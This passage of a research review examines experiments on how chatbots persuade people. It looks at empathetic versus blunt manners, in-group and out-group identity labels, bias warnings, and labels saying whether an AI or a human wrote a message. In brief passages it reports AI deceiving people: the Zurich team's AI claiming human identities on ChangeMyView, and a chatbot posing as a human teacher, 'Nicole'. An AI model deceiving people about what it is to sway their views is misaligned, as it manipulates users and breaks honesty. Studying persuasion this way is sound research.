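The results for trust show that such correlations can mislead. Each additional point of trust in the chatbot went with €0.97 more in donations, and each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. People rated the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence than the optimistic ones. If those links were causal and nothing else mattered, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). They raised slightly more, though the difference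 was only borderline significant. Perhaps pessimism made people feel worse and so more inclined to give, whatever they thought of the chatbot.

The experiment was a weaker test of authority because, in a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognized the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports influence without extra rapport. In the study, 53 participants rated a control chatbot about as likeable and as convincing as the one designed to shift their moral judgements.

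### Feelings toward people on the other side

The chatbot's manner made a clearer difference to how people felt about their opponents. Hruschka and Appel asked participants how warmly they felt toward a person who disagreed with them on the issue, and how well traits such as selfishness and intelligence described that person. After the chatbot argued against them considerately, participants thought better of people who held the opposing view.

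The 0.55 difference in warmth between the listening and blunt versions overstates what empathy added, because the blunt version was instructed to sound unreceptive. The listening version scored only 0.23 higher than the firefighter chat. The remaining 0.32, more than half of the difference, seems to come from the blunt version making people colder.

The receptive version without questions scored 0.55 higher than the blunt version on warmth and 0.33 higher on ratings of character, but it did not score reliably higher than the firefighter chat on either measure. This suggests that receptive wording may mainly prevent offence, while questions do more to improve people's feelings. But the experiments were not designed to separate the effects of wording and questions, and Hruschka and Appel acknowledge that they can't say which part of the listening version mattered.

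Conversations can also aim to change how people feel about a group. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) modelled AI conversations about transgender rights on deep canvassing. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to about six exchanges with GPT-4o or to no conversation. The chatbot asked participants for their views, acknowledged their values and looked for common ground. It then presented transgender rights in terms of moral values the participant had endorsed in a questionnaire, such as fairness or loyalty.

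One participant said they had at first been uncomfortable talking with transgender people. The chatbot replied, "It's understandable to feel uneasy at first," then talked about respect and compassion. When another participant said they would not hire a transgender person, it answered, "I appreciate your candor," and then talked about human dignity.

Right after talking with the chatbot, people felt 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale than people who had not talked with it, depending on the statistical adjustments. Their support for transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations higher, and their willingness to take action, such as signing a petition, was 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher.

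Most of these effects had weakened a week later. In the most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04. The estimate for support for rights stayed at 0.09, but only 1,155 people answered the second survey, too few to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

Uneven dropout may have biased even the immediate results. In the first survey, 12.2% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the group that had no conversation. If the people who left were mostly hostile to transgender rights, the chatbot group would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. When Crabtree and colleagues assumed that the dropouts had distorted the results as much as possible, only the effect on willingness to act remained above zero.

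The experiment also can't show that empathy was responsible, because the chatbot combined it with arguments, moral appeals and suggestions of common ground. For example, it wrote of "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", which implies that it belonged to the same moral community as the participant. The comparison group had no conversation, so the result is the combined effect of everything the chatbot did.

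Crabtree and colleagues compared conversations within the chatbot group to find out what made the chatbot effective. People felt about 4.8 points warmer when the chatbot had emphasized both of their two most important moral values than when it had emphasized neither. But the researchers did not randomize this match, and it did not predict any further change a week later. The chatbot matched both values in only 36% of conversations, because it relied on fairness and care with almost everyone.

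### Willingness to keep talking

In the Hruschka and Appel experiments, the chatbot's manner most affected people's willingness to talk with the same chatbot again, with a difference of 1.35 standard deviations between the listening and blunt groups. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the listening group would be more willing than one from the blunt group about 83% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For willingness to talk with a human opponent, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 58%.

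Participants also adopted the chatbot's manner. Those who talked with the listening version wrote 0.61 standard deviations more receptively than those who talked with the blunt one. But when participants in the second experiment later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, the groups wrote equally receptively.

Whether people want to continue a conversation can differ from whether it changes their minds. For *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (2024), Chen, Shao and colleagues had 3,290 people discuss climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in late 2021 and early 2022. The researchers did not tell GPT-3 to persuade anyone. Using five-point scales, they compared the quarter of participants who were least supportive at the start with everyone else.

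On climate change, this least supportive quarter was 0.42 points less satisfied with the conversation than other people and 0.61 points less willing to continue it. On Black Lives Matter, the gaps were 0.54 and 0.91. Yet their views moved 0.20 points further toward support than other people's on climate change and 0.12 points further on Black Lives Matter. Kaiping Chen, the lead researcher, told the university's news service, "We don't always want to make the users happy" (Barncard, 2024, *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter*).

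These results do not show that dissatisfaction helps people change their minds. The least supportive participants had the most room to become more supportive, and there was no control group to show how far their answers would have shifted without a conversation. The comparison is also between groups, so it does not show whether the most dissatisfied sceptics were the ones whose views changed.

GPT-3's manner varied with the participant and the topic, not at random. It used less positive language with the least supportive participants, perhaps partly in response to their tone. It also gave climate sceptics more links to outside sources, whereas with opponents of Black Lives Matter it tended to state its preferences without reasons. One typical reply was "this is a matter we truly disagree on". The larger shift came on climate change, where GPT-3 offered more evidence. That fits the view that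 persuasion comes mostly from content, although the two topics differ in many other ways.

People also don't always prefer an empathetic chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that coach people to exercise. In its pilot, participants found the non-empathetic version more enjoyable and more satisfying. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and generally wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem less natural. Some participants perceived empathy even in the version designed to have none, so the empathy people perceive can differ from the empathy a chatbot is designed to express.

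### When acknowledgement becomes agreement

A chatbot that readily acknowledges the other side may also stop defending its own. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured changes on both sides of a debate. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated a standard version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side, some debated a version that was given personal details about them, and a control group read a statement.

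Participants' ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one. The control group's ratings changed by 0.75 points, and neither chatbot group differed significantly from it. These figures count changes in either direction, so they include people who became more convinced of their original view. The chatbots' positions changed more, by 1.19 points for the standard version and 1.48 for the personalized one. With the standard version, the gap between participants and the chatbot shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the participants' views.

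In a debate about whether apps should be allowed to sell location data, one participant called the practice dystopian. The chatbot was supposed to defend it, but replied, "I understand the concern," and moved toward the participant's side. A receptive chatbot can acknowledge an objection and still answer it, as Hruschka and Appel's chatbot was instructed to do. If it concedes instead, the person hears less of the opposing case and may leave more confident.

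Jiang and colleagues report that exchanges in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's stance, but their detailed figures show less of an advantage for stories. The chatbot changed its stance after 40% of human messages that contained a personal story, 40% of those that appealed to emotion and 41% of those that used logic.

For changes in the other direction, the researchers looked only at the 73 participants who ended with a different opinion. These participants shifted after 83% of the messages in which the chatbot asked them to consider a source or organization, and after 50% of the messages that used logic. In one such exchange, about age checks on online platforms, the chatbot asked what a participant would want from an independent body that ran the checks. The participant listed some requirements and became more supportive of the idea.

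People were most likely to rate a chatbot's message as persuasive when it used a personal story, but one participant who rated such a message persuasive kept their original view. The analysis leaves out everyone whose opinion stayed the same, so it can't show how well any strategy works in general.

### A cause of persuasion or a reason to stay

The argument that empathy causes persuasion relies partly on intellectual humility, a person's readiness to recognize that their beliefs may be wrong. In the Hruschka and Appel experiments, the listening chatbot increased humility by 0.26 standard deviations, and people who became humbler also tended to end with less extreme views. In the second experiment, the chatbot's manner had a small estimated indirect effect on views through humility, of 0.04 points on the 0-to-5 scale.

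But the listening version did not change views more than the blunt one overall. Either the blunt version had some advantage that cancelled this out, or humility was not what changed people's views. The researchers measured humility and views after the same conversation, so a change in views could also have increased humility. Someone who has just softened their position will naturally agree that new information might change their mind.

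A better argument for empathy is that the chatbot's manner changed people's feelings toward their opponents, which are attitudes too. Empathy may therefore be part of what persuades people when the aim is to reduce hostility, as in deep canvassing. The transgender-rights conversations are consistent with this, but testing it would require a comparison with an equally informative, less empathetic chatbot.

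On policy and factual questions, the evidence favours the explanation that empathy mainly keeps people in the conversation. A very large difference in how well people felt listened to produced a large difference in their willingness to return, but no detectable difference in their views. The canvassing experiment on listening also fits this explanation. It would explain why empathy is associated with deltas on ChangeMyView if posters are more likely to keep reading and replying when a challenger treats them well.

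Empathy might also persuade more people by keeping them in the conversation, but the experiments could easily have missed this benefit because Hruschka and Appel required everyone to send at least six messages. Suppose a chatbot shifts the views of anyone who stays to the end by five points, whatever its tone, and doesn't change the views of anyone who leaves early. If 80 out of 100 people stay with an empathetic chatbot and 50 out of 100 stay with a blunt one, the average change among everyone who started is 4 points with the empathetic chatbot and 2.5 with the blunt one. Empathy would then increase persuasion overall, even though it had no added effect on the people who stayed.

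Empathy probably matters more when people aren't paid to talk and can leave freely, or when one conversation isn't enough. Crabtree and colleagues suggest that lasting change may need reinforcement, and a chatbot can reinforce its message only with people who come back. Hruschka and Appel asked participants whether they would talk with the chatbot again, but did not test whether they would.

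## Experiments that vary the chatbot's group identity

Self-categorization theory predicts that an argument is more persuasive when it comes from a member of the listener's own group. This is hard to test in political conversations between people, because party and opinion are usually linked. An American who discusses gun control with a member of the other party is usually also talking with someone who disagrees. If the conversation goes badly, researchers can't tell whether the difference in party or the disagreement caused it. With a chatbot, they can choose the party and the opinion separately.

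### Party and position varied separately

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose an issue that mattered to them, most often the economy, and described their position. A language model condensed the description into a short statement, which participants could correct. They then rated how much they agreed with it and how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree.

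Participants then discussed the issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke for the participant's own party or the other one, and shared or opposed the participant's position. Most partisans would expect two of the four combinations and be surprised by the other two.

The researchers measured affective polarization as the warmth people felt toward their own party minus their warmth toward the other, each on a 100-point scale. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. They also measured how far apart people thought the two parties were on the issue, which averaged 49.5 points. The table shows the effects in points, compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. The −0.9 figure follows from the other values and the researchers' overall comparison of surprising with predictable conversations.

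| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's position | Expected? | Affective polarization | Perceived gap between the parties | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Agrees | Yes | Comparison group | Comparison group | |
| Own | Disagrees | No | −3.1 | −4.6 | Own party seems less likeable and further away |
| Other | Agrees | No | −5.3 | −9.6 | Other party seems more likeable and closer |
| Other | Disagrees | Yes | −3.0 | −0.9 | Other party seems more likeable |

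Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people respond to surprise. When a Republican chatbot argues as a Democrat expects Republicans to argue, the conversation matches the Democrat's existing stereotype. A Republican chatbot that agrees with the Democrat contradicts that stereotype, which gives the Democrat a reason to reconsider their view of Republicans. People tend to overestimate how extreme and how uniform both parties are, and a surprising conversation may correct that.

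The two surprising conversations reduced affective polarization in different ways. After talking with an opponent who agreed with them, people felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. After talking with a member of their own party who disagreed with them, they felt 2.3 points cooler toward their own side, which accounts for most of the 3.1-point reduction. The gap in warmth can therefore shrink without people feeling much warmer toward the other party.

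Surprise explains people's beliefs about the parties better than it explains their feelings. On affective polarization, the two surprising conversations averaged −4.2 points and the two predictable ones −1.5, a difference of 2.7. The chatbot's party made nearly as much difference (2.6 points), since the two conversations with the other party averaged about −4.2 and the two with people's own party −1.6. For the perceived gap between the parties, surprise made a difference of 6.7 points and the chatbot's party only about 3.

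Kim and colleagues are cautious about the disagreeing opponent's effect on affective polarization. The effect disappeared when they kept only the 1,456 participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, although dropping a quarter of the participants after random assignment can leave groups that are no longer comparable. They also suspect that instructing the chatbot to stay civil helped to produce the effect.

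The experiment also had no control group that skipped the political conversation. Agreement from a fellow partisan may have made people more polarized. If it did, part of each reduction in the table only means that the other conversations didn't cause that increase.

### No change in people's own positions

The four chatbots did not detectably differ in how extreme they made people's own positions. This fits poorly with Turner's account of influence, in which people who hear disagreement from their in-group consider that they might be wrong. Participants who heard disagreement from their own party concluded that the party stood 5.4 points further from them than they had thought, rather than moderating their own view.

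The theory allows for this, since people can also decide that a dissenter is not a typical member. Participants did rate the surprising chatbots as less accurate representatives of their parties, but they can't have dismissed them entirely, because their picture of the parties changed. It also matters that participants had picked an issue they cared about and discussed it only briefly. In other experiments, chatbots with instructions to persuade and plenty of facts produced larger shifts.

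At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a follow-up survey that the researchers presented as an unrelated study. The effects on affective polarization and on the perceived gap between the parties had disappeared. Only people who had talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still saw that party as further from their own position, by 3.9 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation participants had just finished may have shaped their answers, producing some of the immediate effects. Someone who has just heard a Republican chatbot agree with them has an obvious cue when then asked how far Republicans would agree.

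The effects also depended on the participant's party and the topic. The chatbot presented as a supporter of the other party who agreed with the participant reliably reduced polarization among both Republicans and Democrats. The chatbot presented as a fellow partisan who disagreed did so reliably only among Democrats, and it had an effect only on issues other than the economy.

People were most satisfied when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them, and least satisfied when the chatbot disagreed, whichever party it represented. But the chatbot's party mattered more when Kim and colleagues asked how willing people were to discuss politics in future with the group it represented. People were much less willing to talk with the other party, even after its chatbot had agreed with them, than with their own party after its chatbot had disagreed. Shared identity may therefore help keep people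 willing to talk, as an empathetic manner does. In ordinary use, where nobody pays them to continue, people would be more likely to avoid the conversations that reduced polarization.

### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether an opposing identity makes a chatbot less persuasive. Their experiment had 2,144 participants and focused on misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of three messages or a blank waiting screen before ChatGPT argued with them for three rounds.

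One message explained in general terms that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A second warned that ChatGPT had learned from material that leaned toward the other party. For Republicans, the sources named were mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites. For Democrats, they were cable news, X and conservative websites. The third added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump. The researchers could therefore make ChatGPT look like an opponent to either side using only true information.

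Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw no message, by 0.93 after the shorter warning about training material, and by 0.86 after the longer version with Altman. The longer warning reduced the effect by 28% (0.34 ÷ 1.20), with an interval of 16% to 40%, and the shorter one reduced it by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22% with the longer warning.

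In the transcripts, people who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued back more than the group without a message, but they were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might instead stop paying attention to a biased source. An opposing identity seems to have led some people to look for objections while the chatbot made its case.

The warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Still, about 72% of the effect remained under the stronger warning. A chatbot can give reasons that a listener may accept without liking the source, whereas the out-group majority in Asch's line task offered only a wrong answer.

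### A chatbot from a rival country

Another kind of out-group identity, foreign origin, made no detectable difference to how persuasive a chatbot was. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, introduced 403 Americans to a new chatbot. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", developed by an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", developed by a Chinese company. In both groups, the chatbot was GPT-4o, and it argued against each participant's initial view for three rounds. They discussed either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

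On a 100-point scale, people moved about 10.4 points toward the chatbot's position, with no reliable difference between the American and Chinese labels. Their messages gave no sign of hidden resistance. Concessions to the chatbot roughly tripled after the first round under both labels. Only ten of the 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, six when it was labeled Chinese and four when it was labeled American.

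People had noticed the label, and the researchers excluded 40 participants who failed a memory check on what they had read, including the chatbot's name and country. Before the conversation, people also had less trust in the Chinese chatbot's good intentions and honesty, by 0.26 standard deviations, but thought it just as competent. This lower trust did not make it measurably less persuasive. Similarly, in the charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, people trusted pessimistic chatbots less but did not donate less.

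Liu and colleagues also expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive belief in the greatness of one's nation. These people changed their views less than others did, but they resisted the American chatbot as much as the Chinese one.

### Why one label mattered and the other did not

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues tested whether the difference between the labels was small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations of the change in people's views, which is about five points, or nearly half of the average shift. A 28% reduction like the one in the ChatGPT experiment would be only 2.9 points. A separate calculation favoured no difference by about 12 to 1, but the alternative was a broad range of effects, including large ones. The experiment is good evidence against a large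 penalty for a Chinese chatbot, but it could have missed a moderate one.

If the difference is real, one explanation is hostility. Liu and colleagues suggest that many Americans may feel more strongly about the other party than about a distant rival country. The ChatGPT experiment offers little support for this, because the warnings did not work noticeably better on strong partisans or on people who especially disliked the other side. These subgroup comparisons are less precise than the main result, so hostility could still play a part.

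Perceived motive is another possible explanation. A listener who accepts that a source belongs to a rival group might still consider whether it has a reason to mislead them. Neither debate topic gave a Chinese company an obvious reason to mislead Americans, though a dispute over Taiwan or trade would have. The ChatGPT warnings, by contrast, were about political bias, and the conversation that followed was about economic policy.

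A warning does not seem to need to allege a deliberate motive to work, though. The shorter warning attributed any slant to the training material and described it as inadvertent, yet it reduced persuasion nearly as much as the version that mentioned Altman's donations. The general message about bias, which reminded people that AI can be wrong, had no detectable effect. Both effective warnings gave people reason to expect that this chatbot would lean against their side on this kind of question.

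Other results from the Chinese-label experiment fit that explanation. After the conversation, people rated the two chatbots as about equally objective. In three of the four combinations of label and topic, people who rated the chatbot as more objective also tended to move further toward its position. The label may therefore have failed because it did not change how objective people thought the chatbot was. However, the link between perceived objectivity and persuasion is only a correlation, and people may have rated the chatbot as more objective because it had persuaded them.

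The introductions also differed in tone. Participants read a flattering description of the Chinese chatbot as a technical achievement, whereas the ChatGPT messages warned them to be careful. A better test would use one chatbot and one topic, and randomly vary both the chatbot's nationality and whether its makers stand to gain if the user agrees.

Liu and colleagues conclude that labels stating a chatbot's origin may offer weak protection against foreign influence. This conclusion is reasonable for a polite chatbot on a neutral subject. A label that also explained what the foreign developer stood to gain might offer more protection, but they did not test one.

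### Arguments against the user's own party

A chatbot can also argue against someone's party without any label. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the political positions of 43 models, then tested some of them on 1,523 Americans. For each of four topics, including taxes and immigration, they picked the models that leaned furthest to each side. Participants either gave their view of a policy proposal directly or first discussed it with a model for three minutes. They did not learn which way the model leaned.

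The researchers told some models to argue for a side and let others discuss the proposal naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect on people's views, even though the models had measured leanings. Models told to argue moved people about 10.6 percentage points further toward the assigned side than the natural conversations did.

These effects did not differ reliably with participants' trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics or range of news followed. The neutrality result does not necessarily contradict the results of the ChatGPT warnings. Participants already held general opinions about language models, whereas the warnings made a specific claim about the chatbot people were about to use, and only the warnings varied belief in neutrality at random.

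The effect of party was less clear. Across all conversations, people's views moved 6.1 percentage points less when a model argued against their party than when it argued for it, although Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted about equal movement. The difference was no longer reliable when the researchers analyzed natural and instructed conversations separately, and their own pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they want others to repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

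A further reason for caution is that the estimated gap was nearly as large in the natural conversations, where the models had no persuasive effect on average, as in the instructed ones. This makes the gap hard to interpret as resistance to persuasion. The researchers recorded each person's position only once, after the conversation, and people often already hold their party's position. They will therefore agree more often with a model that argued for that position, even if it didn't persuade them. The researchers adjusted for party and ideology, but the adjustment may not have removed this effect completely.

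Even if the gap is real, it concerns the content of the argument. People may resist a conclusion their party rejects, whoever presents it. But in the ChatGPT experiment, the warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's own party, so the perceived slant of the source mattered separately from the conclusion.

### Quoting the parties instead of joining them

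In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo (Sheen, 2025), GPT-4o talked with Democrats and Republicans about legalizing the sale of kidneys or about free trade. It told some participants why members of their own party supported the policy, and others why members of the opposing party were against it. Either message gives a partisan a reason to support the policy. For example, a Democrat could hear why Democrats favour free trade or why Republicans reject it.

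The message about people's own party increased support by 0.33 standard deviations, and the message about the other party increased it by 0.21. Sheen had predicted that the message about the other party would work better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A week later the figures were 0.26 and 0.21, although the chatbot groups combined no longer differed reliably from a control group that had only written about the topic.

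The chatbot did not present itself as a member of either party, so the experiment shows only that the two kinds of party cue worked about equally well. It can't show that either cue helped, because no chatbot argued for the same policies without mentioning a party. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, chatbots that did not use party identity increased support for kidney sales by 0.23 to about 0.5 standard deviations. The two experiments used different models and participants, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that party cues add much.

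That earlier experiment used GPT-3.5 to compare four kinds of argument among 632 people. The chatbot appealed to the number of lives saved, to people's right to decide about their own bodies, or to emotion, or it told a story about someone who needed a kidney. All four increased support at first, and none was reliably better than the others. After seven weeks, only the people who had heard a story still differed significantly from their starting point.

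The seven-week results are thin evidence that the effect of stories lasts longest. The change was 0.22 standard deviations for stories, compared with 0.19 for lives saved, 0.18 for emotion and 0.14 for rights. Only the change for stories was statistically significant, and only barely, which doesn't mean that the four differ from one another. By then, the chatbot groups as a whole no longer differed reliably from the control group.

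### Matching ethnicity and gender

Party is closely tied to political opinion, but many other identities have little to do with the subject of a debate. Tanprasert and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots an ethnicity and a gender, with AI-generated profile pictures. 류 (2024) describes the experiment in slides for a laboratory seminar, *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*. The 36 American participants watched YouTube videos that agreed with their views on tipping and on whether meetings should be held online. After each video, a chatbot argued the opposite side. Each participant used one chatbot that matched their ethnicity and gender and one that did not.

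The researchers also varied the style of argument. The persuasive chatbots explained the advantages of their own position and showed understanding for the viewer's. The eristic chatbots, which argued to win, attacked relentlessly and stressed every difference of opinion.

People's positions did not change significantly overall. The chatbot's group identity affected only some parts of a questionnaire on critical thinking, most clearly the part about re-examining one's own biases and assumptions. Participants reported doing this most after talking with a persuasive chatbot from an out-group. A considerate outsider may give people a reason to question themselves that a considerate insider does not, much as an opponent who agreed with people changed their view of the other party in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But with so few participants and several measures, this result could easily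 have arisen by chance.

People mostly weighed the chatbot's case when its style was persuasive, and mostly strengthened their own when it was eristic. According to 류, some also remarked that the chatbot seemed to argue for the sake of arguing, with no stake in the outcome, even when it was shown with a picture of a person.

The study is too small to show that shared ethnicity or gender has no effect on persuasion. Ethnicity and gender also had little relevance to the topics, since neither has an obvious connection to online meetings. A fairer test would have participants discuss discrimination at work with a chatbot that matches their ethnicity or gender.

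### Adding persuasion or taking it away

Researchers need a chatbot with no group identity as a baseline. They can compare it with an in-group chatbot to find out whether a shared identity makes a chatbot more persuasive, and with an out-group chatbot to find out whether a hostile identity makes it less persuasive. The table shows which of these three versions each experiment included.

| Experiment | In-group version | Version without a group | Out-group version | Effect of identity on people's own views |
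|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No | Yes | Yes | Out-group slant removed 23% to 28% of persuasion |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | None detected, moderate effect possible |
| Sheen, party cues | Quoted own party | No | Quoted other party | No reliable difference |
| Tanprasert and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | None detected |

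Only the ChatGPT experiment included a neutral version, and it found that a hostile identity made the chatbot less persuasive. No experiment compared an in-group chatbot with a neutral one, so none directly tested whether a shared identity adds anything. Four experiments offer indirect evidence because they compared in-group and out-group chatbots, and none detected a difference in people's own views. That difference should have been large if a shared identity helped a lot and an out-group identity hurt.

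One plausible reason for such an imbalance is that users already see a chatbot as reasonably neutral, so labeling it as on their side removes little distrust, whereas labeling it as on the other side can create some. In the ChatGPT experiment, most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about the chatbot's politics. Human groups seem to work differently. In Ušto and colleagues' line task, an in-group majority raised conformity about as much as an out-group majority lowered it.

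Privacy may explain part of that contrast, since chatbot users answer without other members of their group watching. Bots that join group discussions might have more influence, because they can change what the group appears to think.

The labels may also have failed to make people feel that they shared an identity with the chatbot. A Democrat can understand that a chatbot speaks for Democrats without feeling that it is a fellow Democrat, and the published results don't show how many participants felt that it was one of their own. A claimed identity may have more effect on readers who think a person is making the claim, as readers on ChangeMyView did, but the Zurich team did not assign its AI's claims at random, so its results can't isolate their effect.

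## Experiments that vary whether users think they face an AI

A chatbot's claim to be a nurse or a fellow Democrat means little to people who know it comes from a program. Researchers can measure how much that knowledge matters by having the same AI write every message and changing only who people think wrote it. Any difference in persuasion then comes from that belief, not from the AI's skill at arguing.

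In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with that opponent more afterwards, Reason magazine reports. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But opponents who argued unusually well may also have seemed more like AIs, so participants' guesses can't show whether believing they faced an AI made them easier to persuade. Randomly assigning what participants are told about their opponent removes this problem.

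Experiments with written messages can show everyone the same text and vary only the label saying whether an AI wrote it. In experiments with conversations, researchers can hold only the AI's instructions constant, because its replies depend on what people write, and people may write differently to a machine. These experiments therefore measure the label's whole effect, including any change in the course of the argument.

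### Claude or Nicole

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It presented itself either as Claude, an AI assistant, or as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. The 5,198 participants talked with one of these chatbots, watched a video of a real teacher making the case, or watched an unrelated video.

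On a five-point scale, the two chatbots together raised support by 0.36 points compared with the unrelated video, about as much as the real teacher did (0.35). Five weeks later, the chatbots' effect was 0.21 points. Posing as a person made no detectable difference, as Nicole's advantage over Claude was 0.00 points straight after the conversation and 0.02 points after five weeks. The 95% interval for the immediate difference runs about 0.06 points either way, so the human identity probably raised or lowered the immediate effect by less than a fifth, if at all.

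The two versions had separate instructions, and Claude typically wrote more than Nicole (286 words versus 233). If longer replies persuade more, Nicole's shorter ones could have cancelled out a small benefit from seeming human. The published script also has the words "AI Assistant" in front of Nicole's greeting. The label is probably only formatting, but if participants saw it, many would have doubted that Nicole was a person.

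### Identical messages with different labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using written messages. They showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

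The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Participants had noticed the labels, since about 95% of those who saw the AI label and 89% of those who saw the human label believed it.

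The comparison with no label is more useful for policy, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. But among readers who saw no label, about 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A label can't change much for readers who already suspect an AI, and such readers have probably become more common since the experiment in July 2024.

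Older participants were the one exception to the overall result. For them, the AI label reduced the message's effect by about 3 points compared with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, so that the messages could shift opinions. The result may therefore not carry over to more divisive subjects.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 participants against a belief they already held, either a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject. Some participants believed they were talking with an AI, and others with an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other claims, with no reliable difference between the two groups. Telling the chatbot to write more like a person didn't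 change the effect either.

However, the researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as a person, while 21% suspected an AI. These two groups changed their beliefs by similar amounts, which makes it less likely that the study missed a real effect because the label was unclear.

Earlier research had pointed to a larger penalty for AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But how persuasive people find an argument can differ from how much it changes their minds. In another study in the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice considered the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

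### Two experiments in which a human label helped

Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, describes an experiment that tried to separate the effect of seeming human from the effect of seeming expert. According to its abstract, *Artificial Influence?* covered 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Participants talked with ChatGPT for about five minutes. Some thought it was a human expert, some thought it was a layperson, and some thought it was ChatGPT.

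Participants became less certain of their beliefs whoever they thought they were talking to, and 29% switched to a more accurate belief. The expert label increased the change, but the ChatGPT label did not. This suggests that being seen as an expert mattered more than being seen as human. Any reputation ChatGPT has for being neutral or well informed did not add to the change, though Goel and colleagues had considered it a possible reason for ChatGPT's success.

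In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for a human label, although they had predicted the opposite. Their chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and had the same instructions under every label. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person.

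Expertise can't easily explain this result. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of whom would have special authority on a virus, and all three worked about equally well.

The gap may be exaggerated because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their human partner was real, roughly a third of the human group. People who doubt what a researcher tells them may also be harder to persuade, and they did not remove such people from the AI group. If confidence had not fallen at all among those 87, the average drop in the human group would have been about 9 points instead of 13. That is still more than the 7 points in the AI group, but the difference could then be due to chance.

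Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed person and as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. People who rated their partner as more neutral tended to change their belief more. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so they may have found the partner neutral because they had come to agree with it.

### Arguing less with a machine

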